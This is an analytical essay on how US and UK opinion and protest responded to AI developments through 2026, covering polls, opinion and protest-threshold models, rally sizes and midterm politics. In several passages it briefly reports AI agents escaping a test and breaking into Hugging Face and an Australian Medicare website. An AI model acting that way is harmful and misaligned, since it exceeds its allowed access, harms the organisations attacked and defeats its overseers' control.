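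Although the national figure has stayed flat since 2023, opinion has shifted considerably within age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. These changes are too large to be mainly sampling error, even with the smaller sample for each age group. A simulation could therefore match the national figure exactly and still be wrong about both groups. This would matter for a model of protest, because students and pensioners don't join the same demonstrations or have the same things to lose.

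Political groups have moved apart in a similar way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Too much happened in those three years to attribute the gap to any single event. One plausible cause is that President Trump now opposes slowing down AI, which gives his supporters a reason to discount warnings they might have accepted from a neutral source.

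### The incidents of July to September 2026

The AI news of July to September 2026 did not move the polls as much as a newspaper reader might have expected. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the public learned in September of another agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare website. In between, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, and the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace of development.

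Quinnipiac's polls offer the best comparison. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. On 30 September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed", and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who saw AI's impact on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. Polls of this size each have a margin of error of about three points, so a change of less than about four points could plausibly be chance. The August poll also came after the Hugging Face story, so the Reuters/Ipsos comparison mainly captures any response to the resignation and the warnings that followed.

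Fear of AI also changed little over a longer period. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, about 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, which 聯合新聞網 describes as similar to the result in August 2025. This was the opinion most likely to change after agents escaped a test and attacked another company. Over the same period, the share saying the government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% to 57%. The war with Iran may have changed more minds about AI than the incidents did, because it showed people a use of AI that they could picture.

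However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an increase in concern. In its poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The events may have made worried people more worried, which a question about harm and good would not detect because those people had already chosen "harm".

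Public opinion moved faster before the alarming events of summer 2026 than during them. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's 55% in March was an 11-point rise since April 2025. Semafor reports that the share seeing more harm than good in the Gallup and Bentley University survey rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in May 2026. If Quinnipiac's series had kept rising by a point a month, it would have reached about 61% by the end of September without any incident, but it stayed at about 55%.

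Pew's figure rose only from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 during that faster period. A modeller who fits a simulation to Pew's series will conclude that opinion has been stable for three years, while one who fits it to Quinnipiac's will conclude that opinion can move 11 points in a single year. Pew asks how people feel and Quinnipiac asks what they expect, and people can come to expect more harm without feeling much different. It is safest to run the simulation with both series.

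Comparing results from different pollsters can even reverse the apparent effect of an event. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. An AP-NORC survey in October found 64%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two organisations recruit and question people differently, which can easily produce a seven-point gap, so the lower figure is not evidence that rogue agents reassured people.

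For the invented disclosure, these results suggest a shift of no more than a few points in the first weeks, possibly followed by a much larger one as people see how the system affects their own jobs. A pollster would need about 9,800 people in each of two polls, one before the disclosure and one after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change, and most polls are much smaller. Reactions to events that affect household budgets are easier to detect. The share of Americans very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose from 43% in January, before the conflict with Iran, to 74% in October. If the disclosure led to layoffs within months, the public's response to energy prices would be a better guide to the reaction than its response to the Hugging Face incident.

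### An hour of argument

Polls taken months apart can't isolate the effect of one message, because people hear many others in between. Surveying the same people immediately before and after they hear an argument comes closer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind, conducted at a public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

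Roughly 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The midpoint of the median range therefore rose from 50% to 70%, but most of that jump comes from the width of the ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

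People who were new to the subject moved most.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table excludes the one person who had heard nothing before, and the fall among experts comes from only two people. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share agreeing that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority was already 93%, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96%.

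This was an unusual audience. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. No comparison group heard a talk about something else, so some people may have changed their estimates because they felt the speaker wanted them to, or because they had thought about the question for an extra hour. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The most important limitation is that nobody surveyed the audience again a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

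Even so, the gradient by familiarity is worth including in a model as a hypothesis. It would help explain why opinion hardly moved in September 2026. By then, 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so few people were hearing the warnings for the first time. A modeller could give each successive warning a smaller effect than the last. A proper test would show a random half of a representative sample the news of the invented disclosure and the other half an unrelated story, then question both groups the same day and again after six weeks.

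### A model in which people remember their first opinion

An AI event changes some people's opinions directly and others' through their friends, colleagues and families. Mathematical models of opinion represent the second process. In the simplest model, everyone repeatedly adopts the average opinion of the people around them, so everyone who is connected ends up agreeing. In real politics, disagreement persists. Two well-known models avoid producing full agreement.

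The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990 that people never quite let go of their initial view. Let xᵢ(t) be person i's support for a halt to AI development at step t, from 0 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support. At each step:

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) × xᵢ(0)

The sum is a weighted average of people's current views, where wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j, and the weights each person gives add up to 1. The number sᵢ is person i's openness to influence, from 0 (the person never changes their view) to 1 (their initial view stops mattering).

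In an example with three people, support starts at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Each person gives equal weight to everyone, themselves included, and has an openness of 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the first person moves to half of 0.5 plus half of their starting 0.2, or 0.35. The others move to 0.45 and 0.70. The average is still 0.5, so nothing changes at the next step, and the three end up closer together but not in agreement.

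Suppose an event moves the middle person from 0.4 to 0.65. If it changes only their current opinion and their initial view stays at 0.4, the group drifts back to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70, with the effect on the average halving at each step. If it also changes their initial view to 0.65, the group settles at about 0.39, 0.62 and 0.74. The modeller therefore has to decide, before running the model, whether the event causes passing alarm or a lasting change of mind. Pew's figures after 2022 look more like a lasting change, at least for the public as a whole.

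### A model in which people ignore distant opinions

The philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause published a different model in 2002. Their people have no memory of an initial view, but they take account only of opinions that are already fairly close to their own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over everyone j for whom |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

The distance ε sets how different an opinion can be and still count. Everyone counts their own opinion too.

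With ε = 0.3 and the same three people, the first two are 0.2 apart, so they influence each other and both move to 0.3. The third is 0.5 away from the nearer of the two, so they stay at 0.9. The group ends with two people against a halt and one strongly in favour.

If the event first moves the middle person to 0.65, that person is 0.45 from the first and 0.25 from the third. The second and third meet at 0.775, and the first stays at 0.2. The event directly moved one person by 0.25, and the group went from a two-to-one majority against a halt to a two-to-one majority in favour.

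The outcome changes abruptly with the size of the event. If the event had moved the middle person only to 0.5, that person would still have been within reach of the first, and the two would have settled at 0.35. At 0.6, the middle person and the third would have settled at 0.75. Anywhere strictly between 0.5 and 0.6, the middle person would have been too far from both and would have stayed alone. The outcome depends just as much on the choice of ε. With ε = 0.5, all three eventually agree, at about 0.48 without the event and 0.59 with it.

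| Model | Final support without the event | Final support if the event moves the middle person to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Friedkin–Johnsen, event changes only the current view | 0.35, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.70 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, event also changes the initial view | 0.35, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.39, 0.62, 0.74 |
| Hegselmann–Krause, ε = 0.3 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.775, 0.775 |
| Hegselmann–Krause, ε = 0.5 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 |

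In the second model, with ε = 0.3, an activist whose support for a halt is 1 has no influence on anyone below 0.7. Someone at 0.7, who argues for a slowdown, can influence everyone from 0.4 upwards and may bring some of them within the activist's reach. If real people had such a sharp cut-off, those furthest from Soares at the Harvard lecture would not have changed their answers, but people's starting estimates did not significantly predict who did. This is only slight evidence against the model, because there were only 89 people and a second speaker raised counterarguments.

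### What the models have been tested on

Researchers have tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model mainly on small groups in laboratories, whose members state an opinion, discuss the question and then state their opinion again. These experiments are a fair test of how a few people influence one another, but they don't show what value sᵢ should take for people across a country reading about a rogue AI. The Hegselmann–Krause model has a weaker empirical basis. Most work on it consists of proofs and simulations, and ε is hard to measure because people can't reliably report how different an opinion has to be before they stop listening to it.

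Neither model includes salience. A person at 0.9 may think about AI every day or only when a pollster calls, and the equations treat both alike. Poll results also do not translate directly into starting opinions. If 48% of Americans want a pause, that does not mean each of them is at 0.48, and Quinnipiac's "stop" and "slow down" have an obvious order but no defined distance between them. When ε = 0.3, someone at 0.9 can influence the people who answered "slow down" if the modeller places them at 0.6, but not at 0.55.

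Researchers could not use the 2026 polls to choose between the two models, even if everyone agreed on the scale. In the three-person example, average support without the event is 0.5 under both Friedkin–Johnsen and Hegselmann–Krause with ε = 0.3. After an event that lastingly changes the middle person's view, it is 0.58 under both. A poll that reported only the average would show the same eight-point rise, although the three people are spread between 0.39 and 0.74 under Friedkin–Johnsen and split into two camps under Hegselmann–Krause. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, as Pew's panel makes possible, and find out whom they talk to.

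## How protest grows or fades

A modeller could not predict how many people would join a march even with a complete record of their opinions and of whom they talk to. People can hold an opinion without risk, but the risk of protesting depends on how many others do it. A bookkeeper who stands alone outside an AI company with a placard may feel foolish or worry that her manager will see the photograph. In a crowd of 50,000, she has little reason to do either.

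### A difference of one person

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a participation threshold, the number or share of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two others, so the protest would stay at one person. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

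More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r is protesting now, F(r) will be protesting at the next step, and growth stops when F(r) equals r. That happens only when everybody has joined in the first crowd, and at 1% in the second.

Granovetter also modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The protest stops at about six people if the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone joins if it is just above. No pollster could measure thresholds precisely enough to tell whether a population was above or below that value.

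Two cities with the same opinions can have protests of different sizes by chance. Suppose a person's threshold is the share of a crowd that must be protesting before they join, and each threshold from 0% to 99% belongs to 1% of a large population. If crowds of 100 gather at random from this population, about 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% will contain one person willing to start and nobody with a threshold of 1%. At most one person will therefore protest in just over half of the crowds.

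Friendships change the result too. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice. That makes 63 protesters out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Friendships can also make a protest smaller. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the first crowd, where everyone would otherwise have joined, the most common result was a single protester.

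Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter did not test the model on real crowds, and they question its assumption that people know their thresholds and stick to them exactly. In their version, a person with threshold T joins or stays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where L is the percentage already protesting and a smaller m means more erratic behaviour. With m at 0.2, someone with threshold 2 who sees one protester has a 45% chance of joining. The altered crowd contains two such people, so the chance that at least one joins at the next step is 70%.

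A little randomness of this kind makes the final turnout easier to predict, and the effect is stronger in larger groups. Turnout may therefore be more predictable in a country of millions than in a crowd of 100. A modeller should still run a threshold simulation many times and report the range of results, because protest may stop growing at a gap in the thresholds in one run but get past it in another.

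### Grievance, risk and a cutoff

Granovetter takes thresholds as given. Epstein (2002), in *Modeling civil violence*, instead calculates from each person's circumstances whether they will act. Hardship is how badly off a person feels, and legitimacy is how rightful they consider the authorities, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Grievance is hardship × (1 − legitimacy). The person acts if grievance minus perceived risk exceeds a cutoff, which Epstein sets at 0.1.

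Suppose a person has a hardship of 0.8 and a perceived risk of 0.27. If legitimacy is 0.6, grievance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.32. Subtracting the risk leaves 0.05, so the person stays at home. If legitimacy falls to 0.4 while hardship and perceived risk stay the same, grievance rises to 0.48, the difference is 0.21, and the person acts.

Perceived risk is a person's aversion to risk multiplied by their estimated chance of arrest. Epstein sets that chance at 1 − e^(−2.3 × C/A), where C is the number of police officers in view and A is the number of protesters in view, including the person deciding. With one officer and no other protesters, the chance is about 0.9, so a risk aversion of 0.3 gives the perceived risk of 0.27 used above. If one other person is already protesting, the chance falls to 0.68 and the perceived risk to about 0.21. This reduction is just enough for the person who stayed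 at home when legitimacy was 0.6 to join the protest.

Epstein's rule therefore gives each person a threshold of the kind Granovetter describes, and the threshold changes with legitimacy. The table shows how it changes for the same person, with one officer in view.

| Legitimacy | Grievance | Others who must already be protesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | The person never joins |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 10 |
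| 0.7 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0 |

How fast legitimacy falls can matter more than how far. In one of Epstein's simulations, it dropped from 0.9 to 0.2 in small steps, and no large rebellion followed. In another, it dropped only to 0.7, but all at once, and rebellion broke out. During the slow decline, the angriest people came out one at a time, and the police arrested each of them before others could join. After the sudden drop, they came out together, which lowered the risk of arrest for everyone near them.

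The invented disclosure resembles the sudden drop in trust, because the public would learn of three months' silence in a single morning. However, Epstein's result depends on the police holding everyone they arrested indefinitely, as they did in both runs, so early rebels could never return or recruit anybody. People who march legally against an AI company go home in the evening and may bring a friend next time. A slow loss of trust could therefore build a movement against AI companies, even though it failed to produce a rebellion in the model.

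The disclosure also shows that the formula omits expected harm. Nobody has lost a job yet, so most people's hardship is low. Someone whose hardship is 0.1 can never act under these rules, because even with legitimacy at zero their grievance only equals the cutoff. Yet people in comfortable jobs already march against AI because of what they think it will do. A modeller could count expected harm as hardship, but would then have to decide how much weight to give a feared layoff relative to a real one.

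Epstein does not claim to have measured hardship or legitimacy. Lemos (2016) extended the model with social networks, contagious enthusiasm, a sudden collective loss of fear, and legitimacy that responds to events during the run. These additions are all plausible, but they add parameters whose values the modeller has to guess.

### Why a poll does not predict a march

In the Public First poll of 13–15 September 2026, 48% of Americans wanted a pause in AI development. Two days after the poll closed, about two dozen protesters gathered in San Francisco to demand a pause, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

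Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person would join if one other person were already protesting. Nobody starts, so nobody protests. In a crowd of 100 with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, people are much less eager on average, but all of them end up protesting. A poll on attitudes would wrongly rank the first group as more likely to protest.

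Many people who agree with a cause also don't turn up to protest for it. The Dutch researchers Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed people in a community near Amsterdam before and after a national demonstration against nuclear missiles in 1983. About three-quarters of them sympathised with the movement, about one in ten intended to go, and roughly 4% went. If Americans who want an AI pause turned out at the same rate as the Dutch sympathisers, about 2.6% of adults, or some seven million people, would march. Churches, unions and political parties recruited for the Dutch campaign, so a modeller cannot assume that a new movement would match its turnout rate.

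A survey could better estimate people's thresholds for joining a protest by asking whether they would go to a march if 100, 10,000 or a million others were going, and whether anyone had ever invited them to one. Many people would mispredict their own behaviour. But if many said they would join 10,000 others and almost nobody said they would join 100, a modeller would at least know that a popular cause might never produce a large march.

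### AI marches from 2024 to 2026

The groups that march against AI companies differ in what they want. PauseAI, founded in 2023, calls for a halt to the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones. StopAI wants the government to ban AGI permanently and wants OpenAI to shut down, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Pull the Plug, a British group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers over how companies develop AI.

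Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, began by demanding that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to a pause if every other major lab credibly does the same (group's website, quoted in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026). In Granovetter's terms, the group assumes that each company has a threshold equal to the number of its rivals. With five companies, each would wait for the other four, and none would stop even if all five preferred a pause. Public promises would show the companies that they could safely stop together, although they would not lower anyone's threshold.

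The table lists protests for which there is some indication of size.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | PauseAI | Pause on large models | About 20 |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | Pause | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | Pause; citizens' assemblies | About 300 at the peak |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause by all labs | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count |
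| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause by all labs | Over 200 or about 400 |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause; global treaty | About two dozen |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Treaty between the United States and China | About 150 |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Pause; tighter regulation | Hundreds |

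These counts are rough. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimates that 300 people attended the February march at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. For the July march, Financial Express gives about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* relies on a local newspaper's lower figure. A modeller fitting a growth rate to these counts should allow for each being wrong by a factor of two.

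Even so, protests in London have grown, from about 20 people in ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) to several hundred less than two years later. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports "hundreds" at the November march to Downing Street and more than 300 in February, so the movement may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same between the two.

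The San Francisco figures show no sign that the summer's incidents increased protest turnout. The largest march took place on 11 July, five days before the public heard about the Hugging Face attack. The September protest came after two months of alarming news and was much smaller, though it was on a Thursday morning. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of "dozens" of marchers, still far fewer than the 43,000 visitors to the technology conference they passed.

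The November rally is a fairer comparison because, like the July one, it was on a Saturday. About 150 people attended, according to an AFP report on the Greek news site Enikos, which is 25% to 63% fewer than in July. One possible reason is that Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin, so some people may have protested closer to home. Holding many rallies at once also makes it more likely that at least one will grow suddenly by chance. If each of 20 cities independently had a 10% probability of such a protest, the probability of at least one would be 88%, and people in the city where it happened might be no angrier than people elsewhere.

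Interviews with marchers suggest that the news may matter less than who is invited. At the February march in London, Transformer's reporter expected everybody to be talking about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it. They talked about data centres, water, children and art. At the November march, three people quoted by Yeni Şafak all spoke of human extinction or a loss of control. The broader coalition in February did not draw an obviously larger crowd than PauseAI UK did in November, which is weak evidence against McCoy's view that other causes would bring in many more people.

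All of these marches were much smaller than the one in *AI 2027*, which has 10,000 people marching in Washington in late 2026. Even by the higher count, the July march would have had to be 25 times larger to match it. The scenario could still turn out to be right, since almost six weeks of the year remained after the London march, but turnout in London took eight months to grow roughly tenfold. The marchers in the scenario fear for their jobs, while the groups in the table recruit mainly among people who fear superintelligence, so a sharp rise in layoffs might bring out people these groups have never reached.

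On 19 November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, people protested in several places. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* then reported that Elliot Callender was refusing food outside the company's offices in protest at AI that improves itself, and that a second person had just joined him. Trazzi had held a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. A hunger striker has a threshold of zero, meaning they will protest even if nobody else does. One is enough to attract press coverage, though perhaps not to start a movement.

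### Neighbours, artists and unions

People who oppose data centres seldom need a large march, because they can object to a specific project before the local council. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in total between April and June 2025. That total combines cancelled and delayed projects, so it is a poor measure of how much construction the opponents prevented.

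Thresholds help explain why this opposition spreads more easily. Neighbours already know one another, the meeting has a fixed date, and speaking at it is legal and takes an evening. Someone who would feel foolish marching about superintelligence may be willing to complain about a noisy substation. The two movements do overlap. Global Action Plan supported the February march and coordinated several protests against British data centres that same weekend.

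Artists have joined both marches and strikes. Transformer met three picture-book authors and illustrators in London, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". They objected to companies training AI on their work and using it to replace them. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. Their demands included better pay and limits on AI. The strike was larger than the scripted march in Washington, although it is impossible to know how many writers would have stopped work over AI alone.

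A strike ballot solves much of the threshold problem by showing workers how many others are willing to strike before anyone loses a day's wages. Almost 98% of the writers who voted authorised their strike. A march has no equivalent unless the organisers collect promises beforehand. But Granovetter expects teachers without secure jobs to have higher strike thresholds than those with tenure. A sudden capability gain could likewise raise thresholds by making a whole profession easier to replace.

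### The attacks of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. Nolan reports that the man had a manifesto warning of humanity's extinction. According to Transformer, officers found the names and home addresses of other AI executives in his backpack. Two days later, police arrested two more people after a shot was fired near Altman's property. They had no reported connection with the first suspect, and it was unclear whether Altman was their target.

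The suspect in the first attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. The group said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all violence, intimidation and harassment. This was consistent with what one of its leaders had said in 2024, that PauseAI should be a "moderate base" for other organisations and would never condone violence.

Other campaigners have tried to distance themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman later said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

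Many people outside the movement reacted very differently to the petrol bomb. Transformer found social media users, some posting under their full names, joking about it and asking where they could donate towards bail. The would-be assassin in the animal movement's wargame had drawn similar admiration seven months earlier. The players may have been thinking of Luigi Mangione, whom some Americans already saw as a folk hero. Prosecutors accuse him of killing a health-insurance executive in December 2024. Admiring comments don't show how common such views are, because people who were horrified or indifferent had less reason to post.

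A simulation should give people separate thresholds for legal protest, civil disobedience and violence. Threshold models with a single scale treat a petrol bomb attack as a low-threshold act that others may copy. However, someone who throws a petrol bomb at night is not waiting for a crowd, and few people who would march beside 10,000 others would join an arsonist, however many others had joined already.

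### Whether radicals help or harm moderates

Studies of other movements have found different effects of radical tactics, depending on whose support they measured. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020), people who learned of protesters blocking roads or damaging property supported the protesters' movement less. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that support for a moderate group within a movement rose when a separate group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

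A field study is consistent with the second set of experiments. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil repeatedly disrupted the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed a sample of the public before and after, and found that support for the moderate environmental charity Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The gain was small, and other news could have contributed to it. But people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, as the theory predicts.

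Violent protest looks riskier than nonviolent protest. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how American counties voted after nearby protests by black Americans in the 1960s. Democrats gained votes after nonviolent protests, while violence by protesters pushed white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. A lone attack on a house is much smaller than a riot, so it would probably affect votes less.

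Moderates benefit only if people can tell them from the radicals. Most Britons had heard of Friends of the Earth long before protesters climbed motorway gantries, but AI groups are far less familiar. Akshyae Singh, who launched the Frame Fellowship for video creators, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington people mostly ask, "Who are you guys?" People who first hear of PauseAI because a suspect posted on its server may blame the group for the attack, whatever its statement said.

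The July march was at least as large as the one in March, so the attack did not stop people from joining, but nobody knows how many would have come without the attack. In a simulation, the safest assumption is that violence slightly lowers support for the cause as a whole, and that disruptive but nonviolent action increases support for moderates only among people who already know who they are.

### The 3.5% rule

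Campaigners often claim that a movement cannot fail once 3.5% of the population takes part. The number comes from Erica Chenoweth, an American political scientist who studied campaigns around the world with Maria Stephan and announced in 2013 that no campaign in their data with peak participation of at least 3.5% had failed. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people, or 30,000 times the highest estimate for the July march.

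Chenoweth later identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, and described the 3.5% figure as a rule of thumb. Very few campaigns have ever become that large, so even a perfect record would have proved little. For example, if 20 campaigns had passed the mark and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%, so it is not a minimum either.

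It is also hard to tell how much a large crowd contributes to a campaign's success. By Granovetter's reasoning, people with high thresholds join only after many others have, and some will wait until the government already looks about to fall. A peak of 3.5% may therefore be partly a result of the campaign's success. A crowd of 12 million people who were paid to attend would not have the same effect.

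The main difficulty in applying this evidence to AI protest is that these campaigns wanted to overthrow a government or win independence. A regime cannot function once enough of its soldiers, officials and ordinary workers refuse to carry out orders, and a movement of that size usually includes some of their relatives and friends. An elected government that faces a demand for a new policy can wait out the protests. In February 2003, between 1% and 2% of the British population marched in London against war in Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the following month.

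An AI company depends on relatively few researchers, engineers and investors, along with chips and electricity, and 12 million American marchers could not by themselves stop its Chinese competitor. The share of a company's staff who protest might therefore be more informative than the share of the population who do. In November 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. The marchers in September 2026 seem to have recognised this leverage, because they called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to resign. Four hundred people are a tiny fraction of San Francisco's population, but if that many researchers left one laboratory, they could halt a training run, provided that its AI could not yet do their jobs.

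## How public pressure reaches decision-makers

Marchers and voters, unlike researchers who stop work, usually have to get somebody else to act, such as a governor or a company's customers, and that takes time. For each channel, a model of this last stage needs estimates of how long pressure takes to reach the decision-maker and how much it changes the decision. In a sudden capability gain, the delay alone can rule a channel out. For example, a law that takes effect in month 18 cannot slow a gain that ended in month 3.

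The delays in this table are rough judgements, based mainly on American cases.

| Channel | Delay after an event | Can it act within three months? |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Up to two years for Congress, plus two months until the winners take office | Only if an election happens to be near |
| Legislation | Often a year or more until a law is in force | Rarely |
| Local permits | A day for a governor's order, months for a ballot measure | Yes, but mostly on future computing capacity |
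| Consumer boycotts | Days to begin, months to affect revenue | Perhaps, if customers can easily switch |
| Employee dissent | Hours to weeks | Yes, while the company still needs its staff |
| Leaders' fear of unrest | Days | Yes, though leaders may only change their message |

### Waiting for an election

Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years. If a capability gain is equally likely to begin at any time, the chance of an election in its first three months is 3 in 24, or 12.5%. But politicians who fear losing may act long before an election, so a model should let an approaching election influence their decisions.

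The 2026 midterms came less than four months after the Hugging Face attack became public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

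These answers don't show that AI decided the election, because people who are asked about data centres can call them a major factor without having changed their vote. CBS News (2026) attributes the result mainly to the economy and calls the election a referendum on President Trump. The president's party usually loses House seats at midterms, so Democrats would probably have gained some even without anger about AI.

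*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that comes a little closer to isolating the effect. People who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But voters may have adopted that opposition from a candidate they already liked. A better test would compare how votes changed in otherwise similar places with and without a proposed data centre.

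Local ballots give clearer evidence, because voters made the decisions themselves. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures to restrict data centres, of which voters approved 40. Other trackers give different totals. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so these results are weak evidence of how other towns would vote.

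AI industry money supported both sides of the midterm fight over AI regulation. Public First, a network partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who want stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its win rate was higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

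The best-known contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that by the autumn both groups had largely stopped backing candidates in general elections. A simulation in which each dollar buys a fixed number of votes would mispredict both the primary result and the groups' retreat from general elections.

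### What rain revealed about protest

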